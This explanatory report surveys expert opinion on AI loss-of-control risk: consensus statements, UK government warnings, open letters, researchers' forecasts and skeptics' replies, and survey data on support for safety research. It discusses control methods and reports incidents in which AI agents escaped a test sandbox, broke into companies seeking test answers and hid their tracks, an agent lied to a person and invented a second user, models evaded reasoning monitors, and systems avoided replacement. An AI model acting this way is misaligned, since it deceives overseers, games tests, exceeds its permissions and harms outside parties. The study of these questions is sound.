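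The three categories group risks by cause, not by importance or severity. The first covers harm caused by criminals, the second harm caused by faulty systems, and the third harm caused by widespread use of AI, even when it works as intended. Loss of control is in the same category as bad medical advice because both involve a system doing something nobody wanted.

The scheme may also split long-run control risk between two categories, much as the Delphi study's scheme did. A system that resists people counts as a malfunction, while a gradual handover of decisions to AI seems closer to a threat to autonomy.

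### How the wording on loss of control changed

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report's summary of expert opinion on loss of control. There was "broad consensus" that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, but experts disagreed greatly about how likely it was "within the next several years". Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought its likelihood was modest but its potential severity was high enough to deserve attention.

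That last group was reasoning from expected severity. The summary doesn't give the number of experts who held each view, so it could describe a field split into equal thirds or one with a few outliers at either end. Surveys provide those numbers, though they have problems with sampling and wording. The phrase "within the next several years" also leaves out experts who expect the danger later, much as the Delphi study's five-year limit did.

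The 2026 edition describes the disagreement in almost the same way, with experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control still said to "vary widely", according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary. Loss of control would require AI systems to learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The 2026 edition adds that current systems may show early signs of these abilities, and heise notes that AI had become better at operating on its own.

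The change between the two editions is smaller than it looks. According to Tegmark and colleagues, the 2025 edition had already found growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control, and cases in which AI systems used them to avoid being replaced. Early signs of such abilities are also far from enough for a system to escape control permanently. The evidence has grown since the 2025 edition, but experts seem no closer to agreeing on what it implies. Both editions appeared before the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in July 2026.

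The 2025 edition also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early against an emerging risk may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for clear evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to act. The White House council had avoided this dilemma in 2016 by assuming that the same policies would be suitable whether or not the risk was real.

### The Singapore Consensus

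In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Chinese universities and several governments' AI safety institutes. A committee drafted the text, largely from the International AI Safety Report and earlier research agendas, and revised it after participants commented.

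Tegmark and colleagues divide the research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers building systems that behave as intended and checking that they do. Control covers monitoring a system once it is in use and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Advanced systems come up in all three areas, but the main discussion is under control. It follows ordinary tools such as user monitoring and off switches, and deals with AI that may "actively and strategically attempt to undermine control mechanisms". Tegmark and colleagues describe several lines of work:

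- In scalable oversight, a weaker AI supervisor might get extra computing power, or watch two stronger systems debate each other.
- Research on corrigibility looks for ways to make a system accept being shut down or given new goals, even when resisting would help it reach its existing ones.
- Containment keeps a risky system from getting out and keeps thieves from getting in.
- An AI system without goals of its own could estimate whether another system's planned action would break a safety rule, and block it if so.

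None of these is a finished solution. Tegmark and colleagues warn that some forms of scalable oversight might not work for superhuman systems. They also cite the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a controller generally must be at least as complex as what it controls. If so, human supervisors could control only so much even in principle, because they think slowly and their attention lapses.

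Another approach is to avoid building the systems that are hardest to control, which combine autonomy, broad abilities and high intelligence. A program that predicts protein structures is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has no autonomy. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be intelligent and autonomous, but it could do little except drive. The risk of losing control of either system is negligible.

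The table compares where this version and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* place long-run control.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Assessing the risk of losing control | Last of seven topics under risk assessment | Fourth of five |
| Controlling very capable systems | One of three topics under system monitoring, itself one of three parts of the control area | One of two parts of the control area |

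Controlling very capable systems is more prominent in 2026 partly because other topics moved from the control area into societal resilience, which covers preparing society for failures and misuse. The contributors added this area because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. They reported sharp increases in AI-assisted cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes, and thought a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible "within months or years".

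A guide for policymakers in the 2026 version lists seven areas, including cyber misuse, biological security, child safety and mental health. Loss of control comes last, together with oversight of automated AI development, but the contributors don't present the list as a ranking.

Participants agreed on which problems to study, which is easier than agreeing on how dangerous those problems are. Tegmark and colleagues treat the lack of agreement on likelihood as a reason for more research. But like the negotiated declaration, the text shows only what participants could accept after revisions, not how strongly any of them supported each part.

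### Statements in late 2026

By autumn 2026, British officials were describing control as a present problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute, launched around the time of the Bletchley summit, tests advanced models. In October its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had "outpaced several practices" for managing risk and overseeing these systems, and that some risks now emerged while a model was still in development.

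On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. Byrne (2026) published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute believed, but was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It was also highly uncertain whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

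Burnham was more definite. He told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, quotes him as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He read the institute's doubts aloud, but the press release omits them from his quoted statement. Newspaper readers would probably remember the tipping point and not the uncertainty, which is a reason to treat the letter as the better guide to what the government's scientists thought.

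Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

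The last guardrail is partly about misuse, and the others would help against both present failures and future loss of control. Bias and privacy, which the Bletchley signatories listed among their first concerns, are not mentioned.

Burnham also spent much of the day on a near-term concern, AI-assisted cyberattacks. The previous week, hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently using AI tools. He told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but the increase gave ministers a concrete reason to act.

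The government's response to cyberattacks was much more specific than its response to loss of control. The government promised a law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, a review of every department's defenses, and a national action plan within days. The budget had also provided another £500 million for cyber defenses, the protection of public services and the testing of frontier AI. On long-run control, Burnham mainly offered a new cabinet committee, which he would chair, and a proposal for other countries to discuss. This doesn't show that he thought cyberattacks mattered more, because a government can protect its own computers but needs other countries' agreement to control AI development abroad.

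The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, had discussed AI that same month when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. As Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

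The two governments' separate accounts of a private conversation are weaker evidence than the vague sentence both accepted at Bletchley. "Human control" could mean an officer approving each strike, an off switch on every model, or a limit on AI that improves itself, and neither government has said which it meant. Whatever they meant, the goal may be getting harder to reach. The AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

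## Open letters and public warnings by researchers

Since 2015, thousands of researchers have signed open letters about AI, and some have published their own warnings. These letters and warnings reach far more people than a survey does, but they are weaker evidence of what the field thinks. A signature shows only that someone accepted a particular text. Signature counts also can't be converted into a share of the field, because nobody counts the people who read a letter and declined to sign. Those people may have disagreed, worried about their employer's reaction or disliked a single phrase.

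Signing an open letter shows how a researcher ranks risks only if the letter itself ranks them. A researcher who considers biased software the bigger problem, or who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, can still sign a letter about extinction. Individual warnings often include a probability or a date, but each is one person's view, and the most alarming ones tend to get the most coverage.

### The AAAI panel and the 2015 letter

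In 2008, the president of the AAAI convened a panel of leading AI researchers to consider how advances in machine intelligence would affect society (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Thomas Dietterich and Oren Etzioni. One group studied near-term opportunities and concerns, another more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third legal and ethical questions (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*).

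The panel was skeptical overall that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and it suggested explaining to the public why such radical outcomes were unlikely. Selman, a co-chair, recalled in a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel saw "no high urgency for immediate action" and felt that the warnings from outside AI were too alarmist. Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were finally starting to recognize what they saw. This was his impression, and nobody had surveyed the field before and after.

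In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and AI researchers including Stuart Russell wrote, in a passage that Brookings quotes, that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

The Future of Life Institute published its first open letter on AI in January 2015, and more than 8,000 people eventually signed. The letter called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. It mentioned neither extinction nor a pause. An attached research agenda divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part covered jobs and inequality, the law and ethics of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, and four technical problems:

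- verification, or proving that a system meets its specification;
- validity, or making sure that the specification is the right one;
- security against attackers;
- control, or letting people correct a system that goes wrong.

The long-term part covered the same four problems for much more capable systems. For example, the short-term work on control was about how a person could take over from a failing machine, while the long-term work was about how to build a system that wouldn't resist correction. Researchers could sign the letter because of whichever part they thought was more important.

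### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. It also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It didn't rank these dangers, so some people may have signed because they worried about propaganda or jobs rather than loss of control.

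Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

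The sentence ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but leaves out AI's other harms. It gives no probability, date or policy. It also doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so someone who feared an engineered virus could sign it without expecting people to lose control of AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement but didn't support the pause. Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents and because developers could have learned little from them in the extra time. Bengio signed both texts. In May 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that short-term and long-term dangers were both "very serious".

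### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labeling synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed those proposals. In their view, the real harms came from companies exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation to enforce transparency and hold those companies accountable.

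The journal Nature took a similar position in an editorial that June. It pointed to biased decisions, lost jobs and autocratic governments' use of facial recognition, and argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reports. In an extract on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, Nature also objected that talk of doomsday helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The institute's director, Amba Kak, objected that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

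The claim about regulation was doubtful even then. Fortune reported that in May 2023 the White House summoned the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss near-term and long-term risks, and that European lawmakers were speeding up work on sweeping new rules. The letters evidently didn't prevent these efforts, though they may not have caused them.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe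 but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make people worry less about others. But the critics were also concerned about editors, lawmakers and funders, who, unlike participants in an online experiment, have to divide limited pages, hours and money between issues. Researchers could test whether the 2023 statements drew these resources away from present harms by measuring the news coverage, legislative time and research money those harms received before and after. Even then, the effect of the letters would be hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which was spreading in the same months.

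### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The accompanying text listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

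More than 100,000 people have signed. Hinton and Bengio were among the first, along with Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The list shows that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but it is weak evidence of what AI researchers think, because they must be a small minority of the signatories.

### The break-ins of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they were looking for the test's answers, and that Hugging Face detected and contained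 the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents had taken part and tried to cover their tracks. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterward were less dramatic because testers had already given their models internet access, deliberately or by accident. In all these cases, people had removed safeguards to see what the models could do.

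Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI shut down the unreleased model that had taken part, but the incidents changed the public debate. Researchers had long argued about whether an AI system would ever pursue a goal in ways its developers hadn't intended and hide what it was doing. Now they had a real example, and they drew very different conclusions from it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The online version lists 1,171 signatories, while press reports that week put the number above 1,200 and a later count put it above 1,300. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety.

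The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They saw a real risk that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing progress. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

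The statement is about long-run control and mentions neither extinction nor any specific near-term concern. The signatories' comments cover a wider range of concerns. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves itself to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", while Dawn Song of Meta wrote about agents that can find and exploit flaws in software. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurance that the technology would serve the public interest. Only 76 signatories, about 6%, left a comment, so the priorities of the rest are unknown.

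OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording, Axios reports. Employees who signed were therefore not necessarily defying their employers, and some may have signed because their managers had. By signing, senior people at rival companies publicly acknowledged the risk of losing control, which few outsiders would have expected in 2016. The statement doesn't show what proportion of their staff agree.

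| Statement | Signatories | Request | Near-term concerns | Long-run control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | Over 8,000 | Research on robust and beneficial AI | Short-term part of the agenda | Long-term part of the agenda |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 30,000 | A six-month pause beyond GPT-4 | Propaganda and jobs | Replacement by nonhuman minds; loss of control |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds at first | Make extinction risk a global priority | None | Only as one possible route to extinction |
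| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 100,000 | A conditional ban | Civil liberties and economic obsolescence | Loss of control and extinction |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 or more | Tools for slowing AI development | None named | The main subject |

### The warnings of September 2026

Several people who had signed in July later issued stronger warnings individually. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep enlarging its systems at full speed "for much longer". He expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors.

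His argument rests on two technical problems. First, developers can train a model to behave well in familiar situations but can't be sure how it will act in new ones. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other things they had learned. Second, OpenAI checks for such failures mainly by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. This is becoming less reliable because models can do more without writing anything down and are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning.

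Pachocki also said that the strongest argument for continuing to build smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. He still hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He expected misuse and misalignment to become hard to tell apart, because an agent told to do harm might go well beyond its instructions. If he is right, surveys that list the two as separate risks will become harder to answer.

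Two days later Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview, however, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*.

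Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, over a period more than twice as long as Coxon's. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Coxon and Marks described their colleagues' beliefs from memory, and an anonymous staff survey would be a much better way to measure them.

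In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism", including calls for extreme action without evidence to justify it. By the time he published his essay on September 12, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown agents attacking targets unrelated to their task.

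Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would count as a catastrophe on the Delphi study's scale even if nobody died. He presented it as an early stage, with the possible damage growing as AI became more powerful. He also listed bioterrorism and economic disruption as serious risks.

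He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This makes all the probabilities in such warnings harder to interpret, since a person who says "10%" may mean the risk if nothing changes or the risk after the precautions they expect.

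Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The project gave worried employees a way to reach the public, so it can't measure how common their worry is.

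A figure of 10% is not unusual among AI researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about half of those asked gave at least a 10% chance that an inability to control AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. That question had no time limit, whereas Hubinger was talking about the next ten years.

### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and later led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he gave an even shorter timeline, warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*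 (Gibbs, 2026).

In November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. This would be a complete loss of control within the period that surveys usually reserve for near-term concerns.

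Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. That would require AI to be more likely to kill them than heart disease or cancer, each of which causes roughly a fifth of deaths in the United States. On a podcast a few days later, he said that the risk of a takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treats this as an estimate of about 10%, though Christiano seems to have been giving only a rough order of magnitude.

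He cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also described a safety test in which an AI agent lied to a person who stood in its way and invented a second user to back it up. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) recounts the test in *'Sock puppets'*. These examples show that AI is becoming more capable and sometimes deceives people, but they don't show how likely a takeover is. The forecast will also be hard to check, because someone who put the risk at 10% would expect a year to pass without a takeover.

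Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they have better security, which could take six to twelve months. Without that security, he argued, a rival could steal the methods and race ahead while a careful company slowed down. On this view, keeping control of AI in the long run depends on ordinary computer security. He spoke as a private citizen and acknowledged that few people share his position, though in one recent poll more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

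### Researchers who dispute the alarm

The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now runs his own company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he has "zero concerns" about the break-ins and isn't worried at all about AI wiping out humanity.

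LeCun blames poor design and oversight for the incidents. He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and got out because the test environments were leaky, which made the break-ins "totally preventable". He is right that better containment would have stopped them, but OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face, and they escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about. Containment will have to improve as agents get better at finding such flaws. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might lead the next group of agents to attack hospitals instead.

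In Seoul in October, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. He argued that outside mathematics and software development, current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge and doesn't understand the physical world well enough to control humanity. He also expects gradual progress in many separate fields, so no superhuman system could appear suddenly. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, according to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*.

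His exceptions matter because software development is the skill an AI system would need most to break into computers or help build its successor. Pachocki argued that AI could be very dangerous if it matched people at enough things, even if not at everything. LeCun's argument about gradual progress is harder to answer. One company researcher in Severin Field's interviews also expected gradual change, but gradual change is reassuring only if people can respond in time.

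Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the hype about existential risk is "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". Skeptical analysts also complained that such warnings are usually vague hypotheticals. The complaint fits many of the warnings, including the extinction statement, but it fits Amodei's botnet warning less well because he described the event, the likely damage and the date. Peter Slattery of MIT found the danger somewhat credible but saw "a lot of uncertainty" about whether AI can keep improving itself.

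A skeptical argument that the philosopher Nir Eisikovits made in July 2023 is now much weaker. He pointed out that AI couldn't make complex decisions and didn't have enough autonomous access to critical infrastructure to cause a catastrophe, Semafor reports. Agents can now make long series of decisions and obtain access that nobody gave them. Eisikovits was more worried that people would lose important skills by relying on AI, and that worry is no less plausible now.

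### How company interests may affect the warnings

Skeptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. A company with a lead also has reason to favor a slowdown that would keep rivals from catching up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator Dave Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would have to change less than its competitors. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators could stay independent if they worked in the company's offices, depended on its investors for pay and hoped to be hired later.

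Warnings can also cost a company money. Connor Martin reports in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars each. LeCun calls the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, marketing is a poor explanation for that talk. Anthropic also planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk.

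Employees who own shares have an incentive to stay quiet, since a warning could lower their value. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its stock, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. Mills notes that he still owns shares in OpenAI. But he accused both companies of irresponsibility, which would be an unlikely way to promote the industry. Skeptics have interests too. LeCun wants a new kind of AI system that understands the physical world, and his company would probably benefit if investors lost confidence in today's models.

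These motives don't show whether a warning is correct, but they are a reason to look at what companies do as well as what their leaders say. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down. "If you’re doing a very dangerous thing," he told Reuters, "you should just slow down."

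OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions in September 2026 were mixed. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering, and OpenAI held back a model more powerful than those it had released. Anthropic went ahead with its offering, and both companies launched new models that month.

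## Support for safety research and for slowing development

Several surveys have asked researchers what people should do about AI, such as giving safety research more attention or slowing development. These questions give the best view of how opinion has changed since 2016, because respondents only have to state a preference, rather than estimate the chance of extinction or when machines will outperform people, and because AI Impacts asked one of the questions in the same words in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

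Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout that time, but their answers about safety research changed much more.

### The rise in support for safety research

AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with its priority at the time, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who answered "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

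Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but chance alone would very rarely produce a 19-point rise between samples of that size. The further two-point rise in 2023, when 1,329 people answered, is well within the margin of error. The 2022 survey ran between June and August, before ChatGPT launched, and the 2023 survey ran in October, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Nearly all of the measured rise therefore came before the public alarm about AI.

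The rise could have happened without individual researchers changing their minds. The 2016 respondents had published in 2015 and the 2022 respondents in 2021, so many of the later group had probably joined the field in between. These newcomers may have learned about safety as students, while older colleagues kept their original opinions.

Respondents also judge what priority safety research should have relative to its priority at the time, which changes from wave to wave. Safety research grew considerably between 2016 and 2023, so a researcher who always wanted the same amount of it should have become more likely to answer "about the same". The trend may therefore understate how much more safety work researchers came to want. But research on making AI more capable grew too, so a respondent who thinks of safety's share of all AI research may have seen little change.

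The median chance researchers gave to an extremely good long-run outcome also fell, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023. Some may have come to support safety research because a very good future seemed less likely, even though catastrophe seemed no more likely to them. The published figures can't show whether the same people changed their answers to both questions.

One weakness of the question is that respondents didn't have to say what should get less money or attention in return. Many people will support more of almost any worthwhile research if they don't have to choose what to cut. This may have raised the percentage in every wave, but it doesn't easily explain the increase.

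### What counted as safety research

AI Impacts defined AI safety research as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making them more capable. If better performance would reduce a risk anyway, that didn't count. Respondents also saw four examples:

- making machine learning easier for people to understand, for the sake of safety;
- research on long-term existential risks from AI;
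- formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets its specification;
- policy research on how to maximize AI's benefits to the public.

The definition covers both near-term safety and long-run control, though only its second example is explicitly about the long run. Formal verification could make a self-driving car safer today or help people control a much more capable system later. A researcher who wants more work on biased hiring software would answer "more", and so would one who wants more work on controlling superintelligence.

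In 2023 AI Impacts showed half of the respondents a fifth example of AI safety research, about biases in AI, and it made no difference to the results. Respondents may have already counted bias as a safety problem, or they may have paid little attention to the examples. Either way, the trend shows growing support for reducing AI's risks in general, but not whether researchers became more concerned about long-run control than about near-term harms.

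Stuart Russell argues that advanced AI will take people's requests too literally. In 2023, 41% of survey respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who thought it much harder.

Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated Russell's problem as more important, more valuable to work on and more difficult than respondents in 2016 did. At least part of the growing support for safety research therefore seems to reflect concern about misalignment. The trend is evidence that long-run control became more important to researchers, but not that it overtook their other concerns. Most still didn't consider Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems.

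### The 2019 survey of machine learning researchers

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) covers the policy questions from a survey run in September and October 2019, between the first two of these waves. The same survey produced the 2% median for an extremely bad outcome. The team contacted 3,030 researchers, most of whom had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

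Respondents rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage various issues carefully over the next ten years, on a scale from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important"). Each person saw five issues, drawn at random from a list of thirteen. The five with the highest averages were:

- preventing bias in criminal justice;
- making sure that autonomous vehicles are safe;
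- preventing critical AI system failure;
- protecting data privacy;
- preventing mass surveillance.

Four of these are clearly near-term concerns. "Critical AI system failure" is harder to classify because it could mean a faulty program running a power grid or a much more capable system that nobody can stop. Its place in the top five shows that researchers took serious failures as seriously as privacy and surveillance, but it doesn't show that they were thinking of a permanent loss of control.

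The exact order matters little, because almost every issue averaged about 2.5 and each received only about 200 ratings. Hiring bias and unemployment were about 0.3 points lower. The one outlier was reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China, at 1.8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that respondents may have considered those risks real but doubted that companies and governments could reduce them through careful management.

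Zhang and colleagues also asked whether AI safety should get more or less priority than it had at the time, and 68% of respondents wanted it to have more. AI Impacts found the same percentage in 2022, which could mean that most of the rise since 2016 had already happened by 2019. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the difference from 2016 may be due to different definitions of safety. They described it as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operator intends, whereas AI Impacts also counted policy research. The 2019 description also fits the problem of misuse poorly, because a system that helped a criminal operator would be doing what its operator intended.

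Zhang and colleagues report the 2016 baseline as 47%, while Grace and colleagues report it as 49%. With 167 answers, that difference represents three or four people, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

Support for giving AI safety more priority extended well beyond people who had worked on it. In 2019, only 15% of respondents said they were "very familiar" with AI safety, the answer meant for those who had worked on the topic. Even if all of them wanted it to have more priority, at least another 53% of respondents did too.

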